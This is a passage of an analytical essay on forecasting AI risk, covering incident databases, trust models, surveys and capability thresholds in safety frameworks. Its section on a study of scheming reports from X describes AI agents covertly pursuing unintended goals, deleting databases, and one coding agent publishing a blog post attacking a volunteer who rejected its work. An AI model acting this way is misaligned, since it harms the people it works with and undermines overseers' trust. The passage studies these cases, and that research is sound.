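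### Explicit and comparable?

Defenders of these models argue that forecasters who use equations have to state their assumptions, which other people can then inspect, change and compare. The table shows which parameters came from data and which didn't.

| Model | Estimated from data | Assumed or set to match a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese | None | Initial AI risk of 50%, falling by one point a year |
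| Catalini and colleagues | None in the core model | Direction of each effect; the parameters are symbols |
| Baciak and colleagues | None in the trust formula | Independent incidents and no recovery |
| Park and colleagues | Forgetting and learning rates | Scope of AI, social pressure, fixed AI capability |
| Gan | None | Compute growth, payoffs and inspection costs assumed; safety learning and hazard set to match a scenario |

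The defence works well for Gan's model. He marks each parameter as a target, an assumption or a fitted value, and a companion web page lets readers run the model. He also reports the results under both rules about when the danger ends, which shows that the case for a two-year pause depends on the choice of rule. Readers could easily have missed this in a written argument.

The parameters of these models are still easier to inspect than the shapes of their curves. McAleese openly states his rate of one point a year, but the choice of a straight line accounts for the difference between 50 years and 310. Gan's parameter table includes the speed of safety learning, but only the equation shows that each unit of knowledge removes the same share of the remaining hazard, with no minimum above zero. Publishing the result under a second plausible shape would expose such choices better than a longer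 list of parameters.

The models are even harder to compare because Gan measures capability between two milestones, while Park and colleagues measure it against experts' test scores. A value of 0.85 on one scale therefore has no equivalent on the other. Trust means fidelity to human intentions in one model and the absence of incidents in another, and pollsters ask about neither.

Two models can disagree widely even when they estimate the same quantity. A year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 49% in McAleese's model and from 75% to about 40% in Gan's. Some of the gap is reasonable, since Gan's researchers have a year's pause and much more capable AI to study. But neither estimate is based on observations of how fast safety research reduces danger, so comparing the models doesn't help settle the disagreement.

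## What incident records and measurements of trust show

Models like McAleese's and Gan's describe catastrophes, but researchers also record the smaller failures that AI systems have already caused. The best-known series comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives 149 for 2023, a figure taken from the previous year's AI Index.

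The count grew 1.56-fold in the first year and 1.55-fold in the second, which on an exponential is a doubling time of about 19 months. The series can't be used to test the hazard rate in a model like Gan's, because that rate describes a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But it is relevant to the weaker assumption, made in many forecasts, that harm from AI follows a smooth exponential.

### Three annual counts

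An exponential curve through the first two counts predicts 364 incidents for 2025, and the database recorded 362. This match is closer than should be expected, because even if the underlying rate were exactly exponential and incidents occurred independently, chance would typically make the prediction miss by about 60.

A logistic curve also passes through all three points. The formula that Prasse and colleagues used for epidemics gives the curve's ceiling, and small changes to the last count move that ceiling enormously.

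| Incidents in 2025 | Ceiling of the logistic, per year |
|---|---|
| 343 | about 900 |
| 355 | about 1,900 |
| 362 (recorded) | about 7,400 |
| 365 | None: no logistic curve passes through the points |

Chance variation in a count of 362 is about 19 in either direction, so every row is compatible with the record. A quadratic curve, in which the yearly increase grows by 45 incidents a year, fits exactly as well. It predicts 536 incidents for 2026 and the exponential predicts 564, so one more annual count will do little to distinguish them. For 2030, the quadratic predicts about 1,700 incidents and the exponential about 3,300.

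The growth rate for 2025 is unsettled. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) puts the rise in the same database at 46%, not 55%. Late reports may explain the difference, since raising the 2024 total from 233 incidents to 248 would give 46%.

### From an event to a database entry

A failure enters the database only if someone notices it, realises that AI was involved and is willing to talk about it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the database and a similar catalogue, AIAAIC, draw mainly on news and trade media, so a journalist usually has to find the failure interesting too. Finally, someone has to submit the case and an editor has to accept it.

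Each step loses some kinds of cases more than others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Harms that build up slowly across many users are even harder for a company's own monitoring to catch. News coverage further skews the record towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

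Incident counts also depend on the definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, whereas the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an incident by actual harm. Yet the OECD's monitor, which also tracks hazards, has far higher totals. It reached 435 a month at the start of 2026 and averaged more than 300 in recent months, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Even 300 a month is about ten times the AI Incident Database's rate for 2025.

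Nobody has settled what counts as one incident, either. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure should count once or many times, and how to count a harm that one model causes to thousands of people. Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem when estimating how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users seeking support from them. An automated search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. It found 12 for 2025: six individual cases, three safety tests and three broader accounts, one of which came from an OpenAI statement about its users.

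The number of entries rose sixfold, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they covered rose at least 5,000-fold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. That larger increase is probably due much more to who published totals in 2025 than to any change in the chatbots.

These influences combine by multiplication. Write E for the amount of use (epidemiologists call it exposure), h for the number of harmful events per use and r for the share of those events that reach the database. The recorded count is then

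N = E · h · r,

and its growth rate is the sum of the three separate growth rates. A 55% rise in N could mean that people used AI 55% more, that each use became 55% more dangerous, or that journalists covered a 55% larger share of the failures. The count alone can't distinguish these, and a convergence model that treats N as risk has assumed that E and r stand still.

### Correcting for delay and attention

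Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, use methods from disease surveillance, where case counts have the same faults. They estimate how late reports usually arrive, fill in the events still missing, and then divide by a measure of use. If they think public attention has distorted the counts, they finally adjust for that too.

Reporting delays can make a growth curve appear to change shape. Abraham and colleagues found 75 self-driving car incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. If, for illustration, delays follow an exponential distribution with that average, only 59% of a year's events would be in the database when the year ends, and 76% three months later. Counting incidents by event date would make the latest year's total too low, so steady exponential growth would appear to level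 off. Counting them by report date avoids this error but treats old events as new ones.

The measure of use is good for cars because California publishes the miles that self-driving cars cover. No similar data exists for deepfakes, the fake images, audio and video that AI can produce. Abraham and colleagues instead count the people who have bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and halve each bookmark's weight every 24 months. This measures developers' interest, and fraudsters could make ten times as many fakes with the same programs without adding a bookmark.

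The adjustment for attention can remove part of a real increase in incidents. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues use Google searches for the word and remove the part of the incident count that moves with search volume. This corrects for inflated reporting if people search more because they have read about fake videos, but they may also search more because criminals have started to target them.

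Media attention and incident records also reinforce each other. Early in 2026 the AI Incident Database, which collects news stories, published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran an article based on the post, which its headline described as a study.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that their method, and all others like it, are inadequate for determining risk. They recommend that panels of experts use such calculations as an aid and judge only what phase a harm is in, for example whether it is still rare, expanding rapidly or already routine. This modest recommendation is sensible given what the data can support. They reached these conclusions even though, for self-driving cars, they could compare the news-based counts with a legally required record of collisions, which is rarely available.

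Mengesha and colleagues also estimate only the direction of change. They sort each problem into one of four groups by whether use is rising and whether harm per use is rising. Estimating the change in harm per use requires estimates of both harm and use at two dates, so it combines four errors. If each estimate could be off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the change could be off by a factor of four. They trust trends more than levels because biases that stay the same from year to year cancel out.

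### Incidents divided by use

A large change can be detected even with a fourfold margin of error, and Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), a group of insurance specialists and AI researchers, report a fivefold one. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they try to measure AI incidents relative to usage, as road deaths are measured per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, safety disclosures by OpenAI, and safety disclosures by Anthropic. Their usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. They set each series to 1 in 2023 where they had data for that year.

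By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3. Incidents had roughly doubled each year, but incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. So the number of incidents can rise steeply even as the technology becomes safer per use.

Trout and colleagues checked whether any one series was responsible for the fall in the ratio. They left out one series at a time, then every possible pair, and the ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception kept only the two companies' disclosures, which have little data for 2023. This check can't detect a bias that most of the series share, such as a growing reluctance to report failures in public.

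The size of the fall depends heavily on what goes into the ratio.

| Incidents | Use | Period | Ratio at the end (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full incident index | Full usage index | 2023–2025 | 20% |
| AI Incident Database, generative AI | Business spending on models | 2023–2025 | 9% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending on models | 2023–2025 | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 88% |

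Only the last row takes both numbers from the same company, and there the ratio barely fell. That row covers a single year, but at the average pace of the full index the ratio would have dropped to 44% in that time. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide a real improvement. The other rows could overstate the improvement. Business spending grew 25-fold, but opportunities for a newsworthy failure probably grew less. Models that reason at length also process far more text for the same task, which inflates the usage index even if people give them no more tasks.

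Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They call the result directional and say that three annual points can't formally establish a trend. The lead author works for a company that insures AI risks, but the report doesn't play down those risks. They warn that the worst incidents are getting worse, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. A falling ratio of incidents to use doesn't reflect this increase in severity, because it counts every incident equally.

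In these indices, risk per use fell to 20% of its starting level in two years, which a risk model could represent as a decaying exponential with a half-life of about ten months. Total risk, which is risk per use multiplied by use, doubled about every 12 and a half months by the same indices. Risk per use matters to a user deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer, but total risk is the relevant measure for forecasting harm to society.

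### Scheming reports on X

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports a much faster exponential. It defines scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its users or developers did not intend. Laboratory tests had produced such behaviour, but critics objected that the tests were artificial. The three researchers, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, therefore looked for cases from ordinary use in screenshots and shared chats posted on the social network X.

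They covered the 152 days from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and narrowed the posts down in stages:

1. A search for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting deception or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chat. This returned 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour that a mundane error explains less well. In all, 895 posts scored 5 or more.
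4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, one of which accounted for 112 of them. This left 698 incidents.

In a trial on 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But most of the incidents are weak cases. Nearly three-quarters scored exactly 5, and only one reached 8. In that case, a volunteer rejected a coding agent's contribution to a widely used software library, and the agent then published a blog post attacking the volunteer. The 698 incidents also include some that were misaligned but not covert, or covert but not misaligned, so not all of them are scheming in the strict sense.

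The first 32 days produced 65 incidents and the last 32 produced 319, a 4.9-fold increase. To estimate a growth rate from all 152 days, Shaffer Shane and colleagues used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events. It assumes that the expected number of incidents μ on day d follows

ln μ = a + βd,

which is an exponential with growth rate β. They found β = 0.013 a day, or growth of about 47% a month.

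People were also talking about AI more by the end. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI 1.3-fold. The researchers therefore added both to the equation:

ln μ = a + βd + c₁ ln P + c₂ ln Q,

where P is the day's number of screened posts and Q its number of negative posts. The coefficient β now measures only growth that the volume of discussion doesn't account for. It fell to 0.008 a day, or about 27% a month. Over a year, 47% a month multiplies the count by about 100, and 27% a month by about 18.

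The controls remove growth from more people posting or complaining about AI, but not growth from wider use of AI agents, because the equation has no measure of use. Several popular agents came out during the five months, including the open-source framework OpenClaw, and each new user might see an agent delete the wrong files. The controls also can't account for users becoming quicker to recognise such behaviour or more willing to publish the evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that any of these could explain the rise and that their method can't reliably track how prone the models are to scheme.

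The controls may also remove too much of the growth. Striking incidents make people post about scheming, so the incidents may have caused part of the rise in P. The true growth rate unrelated to chatter could then be above 27% a month.

The Poisson model overstates the evidence for the remaining trend, because the daily counts vary 1.8 times as much as the model allows. Under that model, the chance of noise producing so strong a trend is below one in a billion. A version that permits the extra variation gives p = 0.006, so growth is still the likely explanation.

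The regression assumes exponential growth, so it cannot establish that the growth was exponential, but the published totals allow a rough check. The 88 days between the first and last 32 days had 314 incidents, while an exponential matching both ends would have produced about 415. Growth was therefore flatter in the middle and steeper at the end than an exponential, which looks more like a jump in early 2026 than steady compounding. Several new agent models appeared in February, which makes a jump plausible. This evidence does not justify extending either growth rate through the rest of the year.

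*Scheming in the wild* still shows that some of these behaviours occur outside the laboratory. It also shows how much news-based records miss, since the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the 698 cases. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, and the researchers found no catastrophic incident. They add that incompetence could explain many of the worst cases, such as deleted databases, at least as well as scheming.

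### Trust in a tool

Convergence models often assume that trust falls as incidents accumulate. In the formula of Baciak and colleagues, lost trust never returns, so people should have been abandoning AI systems as use spread. Instead, ChatGPT had an estimated one billion weekly users in early 2026, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI*. Use is a poor measure of trust, however, because people also rely on tools they doubt. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors, while business spending on it was rising rapidly.

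Experiments measure trust more directly by asking people to rate it repeatedly while they work with a machine. In a 1992 study, John Lee and Neville Moray had volunteers run a simulated pasteurisation plant whose automatic controls sometimes failed. Trust fell after a fault and then recovered, and both changes took time. A smooth exponential decay curve can't represent the recovery or the fault that caused the fall.

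Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang published a model in 2021 that follows trust from one task to the next. It builds in three regularities from earlier experiments: trust on one task depends on trust on the last, failures lower it more than successes raise it, and it settles down with experience. A person's expected trust is

T = A / (A + B),

where A grows by a fixed amount s after every success and B grows by a fixed amount f after every failure. They tested it on 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. Its typical error in predicting their trust was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

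If the machine succeeds on a share q of its tasks, trust in this model approaches

qs / (qs + (1 − q)f).

If a failure weighs three times as much as a success and the machine works 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.75, however many failures the person sees. A more reliable machine would raise that level.

Early in a person's relationship with a machine, trust that is settling at that level looks like exponential decay, which can mislead a forecaster. The start of a logistic curve looks like an exponential for the same reason. If someone starts with A = 9 and B = 1, their trust is 0.9 at first and 0.82 after ten tasks with an average number of failures. An exponential through those two readings predicts 0.35 after 100 tasks, but the model gives 0.76.

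A failure also reduces trust less when a person has more experience. With A = 9 and B = 1, a single failure cuts trust from 0.90 to 0.69. With ten times the experience, A = 90 and B = 10, it cuts trust only to 0.87, so a constant decay rate can't represent both people. These experiments last hours at most and use machines with a narrow job, so they are weak evidence about where trust in a general-purpose chatbot would settle. They are better evidence against a model in which trust depends only on calendar time.

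### Public concern and trust in companies

Surveys cover larger populations over longer periods, but their questions are usually about AI in general or the companies that develop it. The polling organisation Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned.

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
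| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

The share who were not mainly concerned fell from 63% to 50% in four years. Smooth exponential decay between those two figures would have put it at 56% in 2023, but it was 48%. Nearly all of the change came in a single step in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and opinion barely changed after that. Incidents in the AI Incident Database more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, with no visible effect on answers to this question. Concern also differs from distrust, since a person can worry about AI's effect on jobs and still believe what a chatbot tells them.

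Trust in the companies has declined more clearly. The communications firm Edelman found that the share of people who trust AI companies fell from 61% in 2019 to 53% in 2024 across the countries it surveyed, and from 50% to 35% in the United States. If the decline were exponential, trust would halve about every 25 years internationally and every ten years in the United States. But with only two data points, a straight line or a sudden drop would fit just as well. Over the same five years, hundreds of millions of people began using these companies' products.

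## How critical thresholds are set and how they move the date

Edelman's surveys of trust in AI companies don't identify a level at which distrust starts to change what people do. Forecasters who want a date have to choose that threshold themselves, as they do for capability and risk. Different choices can move the date by years, even when forecasters agree on the curve.

### Four ways to set a threshold

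METR forecasts when the 50% time horizon will reach one month, which it counts as 167 working hours. This threshold is a convention, and nothing in METR's data suggests that AI becomes more useful or more dangerous at exactly that point. The main argument for 50% is that testers can measure it. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length and almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

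The European Union's AI Act also uses a round number, treating a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk but would still use it as a first filter because regulators can measure it early.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases its threshold on human performance. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. This threshold has a clear economic meaning, which a time horizon of 167 hours lacks. But no such system exists yet, so forecasters have to guess how it would score on today's tests.

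A critical threshold can be a limit on tolerable harm. US aviation guidance, for example, allows failures that would prevent a safe landing at most once per billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds because they set the acceptable level of risk directly. They also warn that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and that a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

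A worked example for cyberattacks shows how much the estimates matter. For each of ten kinds of attack, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attacks a year by their chance of success and the damage per success, then adds the results. The baseline is global damage of about $500 billion a year (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). The paper estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year, far above its reference level of $1 billion, which is taken from Californian and New York law.

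The paper acknowledges that most of the inputs are its own assumptions, and the result is little help in locating a capability threshold. The same calculation still gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the paper's main test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The paper therefore proposes triggering extra safeguards when a model completes the simulated attack once.

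Park and colleagues used simulations to find a tipping point in dependence on AI. The AI Futures Model contains another tipping point, which concerns research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does all the research, better taste speeds up progress, but ideas also get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without extra computing power.

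The threshold is a ratio of exactly 1 between each doubling time and the one before, below which doublings get shorter, so nobody has to choose it. Estimating whether AI will be above or below it is harder. The AI Futures Project based its estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. In its median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of its simulations the doublings get shorter, so the results are weak evidence for either side.

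### What a higher threshold costs in time

On an exponential, doubling the threshold delays the crossing by one doubling time. Raising the threshold from a horizon of one month (167 working hours) to one of 125 working years (about 250,000 hours) adds log₂(250,000/167), or about 10.5, doublings. The doubling time in Moss's linear fit is 4.3 months, so the crossing comes nearly four years later.

The date also depends on the required success rate, as Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out about METR's chart. The table uses a slope β of 0.6 for the success curve, close to the value for Claude Opus 4.6.

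| Change in the threshold | Doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One year to three years | 1.6 | 7 months |
| 50% to 80% success | 3.3 | 14 months |
| One month to one year | 3.6 | 15 months |
| 50% to 98% success | 9.4 | 40 months |
| One month to 125 years | 10.5 | 45 months |

METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% success or more. Requiring 98% success instead of 50% delays the forecast date by almost as much as raising the required task length from a month to 125 years. This assumes that the success curve keeps its shape at high success rates, where METR can't check it with its tests.

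The choice of threshold affects the date less when growth is superexponential. Suppose the first doubling after a one-month horizon takes 4.3 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches 125 years after 29 months, instead of the 45 months it would take with a constant doubling time, and it passes every higher threshold within another 14 months.

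On a logistic curve, by contrast, the crossing date gets later without limit as the threshold nears the ceiling. If the early doubling time is 4.3 months, then starting from half its ceiling the curve takes 14 months to reach 90%, 29 months to reach 99% and 43 months to reach 99.9%. It never crosses a threshold set at the ceiling itself.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa represents the share of AI research that AI can do as a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The curve never reaches its ceiling, so he forecasts when AI will reach 99% automation, with a median date in 2032. The coding curve in the AI Futures Model has a default ceiling of 105%, so it passes 100% at a definite time.

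The AI Futures Project argues that a ceiling of exactly 100% would unrealistically imply that people always remain better at some important coding tasks. This is a reasonable argument for a ceiling above 100%, but not for 105% specifically, which METR calls somewhat arbitrary. With the 4.3-month doubling time used above, full automation comes 19 months after the inflection point if the ceiling is 105%, and 29 months after it if the ceiling is 101%.

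### Choosing a horizon for the automated coder

The AI Futures Model tracks effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) rather than simply extending METR's line to a date.

1. The forecasters estimate how the 80% time horizon rises with effective compute.
2. They choose the horizon that they think an automated coder would have.
3. From these they work out how much effective compute such a system needs.
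4. They simulate when a leading company will reach that amount, allowing for slower growth in spending and staff, and for help from AI itself.

The AI Futures Project calls the choice in step 2 a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, wondered in December 2025 whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it reaches 100 years more than three and a half years after it reaches one month.

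The same disagreement affected an earlier forecast, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which concerned a "superhuman coder" that could do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland required a horizon of ten years for this milestone, and a colleague required six weeks. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses one month for a less demanding milestone, the point where automation might start to speed up AI research substantially.

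In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement for the automated coder from three years to one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this change to the "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, because METR's new tasks showed faster growth and the latest systems had continued that trend.

A plain exponential can separate the two changes. The table gives the time until the horizon meets each requirement, starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

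| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 68 months | 49 months |
| One year | 59 months | 43 months |

With the old requirement, the faster growth rate brings the date forward by 18 or 19 months, and lowering the requirement brings it forward by another six. Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His model assumes superexponential growth, so the lower requirement probably accounted for even less of the change.

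Lifland's forecast also suggests that the new measurements mattered more than the lower threshold. His median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the update lists no change to his requirement. His new doubling time was 4.5 months, though some of the faster growth came from METR's change of tasks.

Lowering the threshold was a defensible response to Opus 4.6. If a system with a short horizon already does more of an engineer's work than expected, an automated coder may need a shorter horizon than previously assumed. But Kokotajlo used the model both as a point on the trend and as a reason to lower the threshold. The second use relies on his personal judgement of how impressive the model is, rather than on a measurement that others can check.

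The assumed shape of the curve affected the date more than either change did. In the December 2025 model, replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth moved Kokotajlo's date from 2029 to 2034. Exponential growth with a four-month doubling time gave 2030. Kokotajlo doubted that the other settings should stay fixed in this comparison, because a forecaster who expects exponential growth also interprets long horizons differently.

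### Can task length measure a job?

A longer horizon may not be enough to automate a job. METR points out that most work lasting months requires collaboration, whereas METR's own tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person. So it is unclear whether a system with a three-year horizon could complete a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or do the whole job alone. Horizons also differ widely between kinds of task, so a system could exceed any required horizon on software tasks and still fail at another part of an engineer's job.

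The forecasters originally allowed for the gap between test tasks and real work partly by requiring a very long horizon. Lifland, for example, required ten years. The AI Futures Project also argued that AI will eventually outperform people at every task length, so the horizon should at some point rise steeply to infinity. If it does, an error in the required horizon changes the date very little. But even an infinite horizon on METR's tasks would not prove that a system could do work those tasks leave out.

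By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had largely accepted the objection. It wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It kept the time-horizon method but added two others, and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

### Measuring speed-up or revenue instead

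The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 32 in the full model's median case. Kokotajlo expects the true figure to be lower, because the model leaves out the possibility of using AI to finish coding tasks less efficiently than people would. The table compares both requirements for three estimates of today's uplift. He treats the estimate of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. It is the low end of a METR study that METR thinks was biased downwards. The estimate of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate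 their uplift.

| Uplift today | Time to an uplift of 20 | Time to an uplift of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 months | 48 months |
| 2 | 21 months | 25 months |
| 4 | 13 months | 17 months |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 delays the date by only three and a half months, while changing the estimate of today's uplift moves it by up to 31 months. So the uplift method reduces the uncertainty about the threshold, but uncertainty about today's uplift becomes a much larger problem. Careful studies of how much AI helps engineers would now improve the forecast more than further debate about the requirement.

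The revenue method extends the leading AI developer's annual revenue until it reaches a level that the forecasters associate with an automated coder. They expect revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year at first, so doubling the required revenue would delay the forecast date by four to five months. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of them suggested watching for AI coding revenue to approach the combined income of all software engineers. That threshold is easier to interpret than a task length, but revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells instead of using for research.

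All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project considers somewhat encouraging. However, the same people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results as they chose, but acknowledge they may have unconsciously confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters. The agreement would be stronger evidence if separate groups had set the inputs.

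### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities. Koessler and colleagues recommend first working out tolerable levels of risk, using them to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions. But according to Anterola and colleagues, the companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification.

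In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards for its "High" cyber level. Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered nothing under that framework.

For AI that speeds up AI research, the companies base their thresholds on rates of progress. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy refers to progress at double the rate expected without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. OpenAI's 2025 framework refers to a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up "for several months". Google DeepMind's framework gives no figure and refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates.

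Anterola and colleagues show that the numerical thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI can be equivalent. Suppose capability normally grows as exp(r₀t), with t in years. If it grows at s times that rate for a period Δ, it ends up ahead of its usual trend by a factor of

exp((s − 1)r₀Δ).

If progress runs at s times the usual rate for Δ years, the extra progress is (s − 1)Δ, measured in years at the usual rate. Twice the usual rate for one year gives (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year. Five times the usual rate for three months gives (5 − 1) × ¼, which is also 1 extra year. The same formula applies if capability normally grows linearly.

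This equivalence depends on "several months" meaning three.

| Meaning of "several months" | Extra progress at five times the usual rate |
|---|---|
| Two | 8 months |
| Three | 12 months |
| Four | 16 months |
| Six | 24 months |

It also requires both companies to use the same baseline rate of progress. OpenAI uses the rate in 2024, while earlier versions of Anthropic's threshold used the average rate from 2018 to 2024. If progress in 2024 was faster than that average, OpenAI's threshold is harder to reach.

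Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold of progress at five times the trend for at least three months. They chose this less demanding rule because every company could accept it, and any company could adopt a stricter one. However, a year of progress at four times the trend would add three extra years of progress without meeting the threshold. A rule that required the same total extra progress, but at any rate, would catch both a short burst and a long, moderate acceleration.

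They tested their proposal on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview in 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Their baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as the baseline, which is below their threshold. By the formula above, the 134 days produced about seven months of extra progress.

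The test measures past progress, which developers made before Mythos Preview was available to help them. Because it uses release dates, a company can also lower its measured rate by delaying a release. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may need to observe models before release. They keep the baseline fixed because, if it were updated every year, steady acceleration would raise the baseline along with the measured rate, and the threshold might never be crossed.

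### Readings close to the line

Measurement error turns the date of a crossing into a range. If a time horizon doubles every 4.3 months and its measurement could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the range is almost nine months wide. On a logistic curve with the same early doubling time, an error of 1% of the ceiling in either direction gives a range of about two weeks for a threshold at half the ceiling and about seven months for one at 98% of it.

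The index scores in the Mythos Preview test came from a chart, so they are slightly imprecise. If each of the four scores is off by up to one point, progress could have been anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast as the baseline. That range is well below five, but its lower end is close to Anthropic's twofold threshold.

METR's later estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier pace, was closer still. Its interval includes values above and below 2, so the data can't show whether the pace had doubled. The speed-up also depends on the baseline. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimated, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. The speed-up relative to that rate is only 1.6 times, assuming AI contributed nothing before the acceleration began.

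Small tests have the same problem. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts with biological protocols, scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the threshold of 2 that the company had set in advance. The samples were small and Anterola and colleagues found no published confidence intervals, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the true ratio for Opus 4.5 was below 2. A model with a 5% chance of completing the simulated network attack on each attempt would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time.

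The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of results should, on average, make the date of an automated coder more certain. But the uncertainty could grow if the milestone turned out to be further away, because computing power and staff are expected to grow more slowly in later years, which would spread out the possible dates.

Better measurement also can't locate a threshold in a change that has no clear boundary. The AI Futures Project defines the automated coder as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. A reader in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* discussion asked how anyone would know when that point had been reached, since companies may never face that choice. The reader added that AI might make development 10 or 100 times faster while a few engineers remained indispensable.

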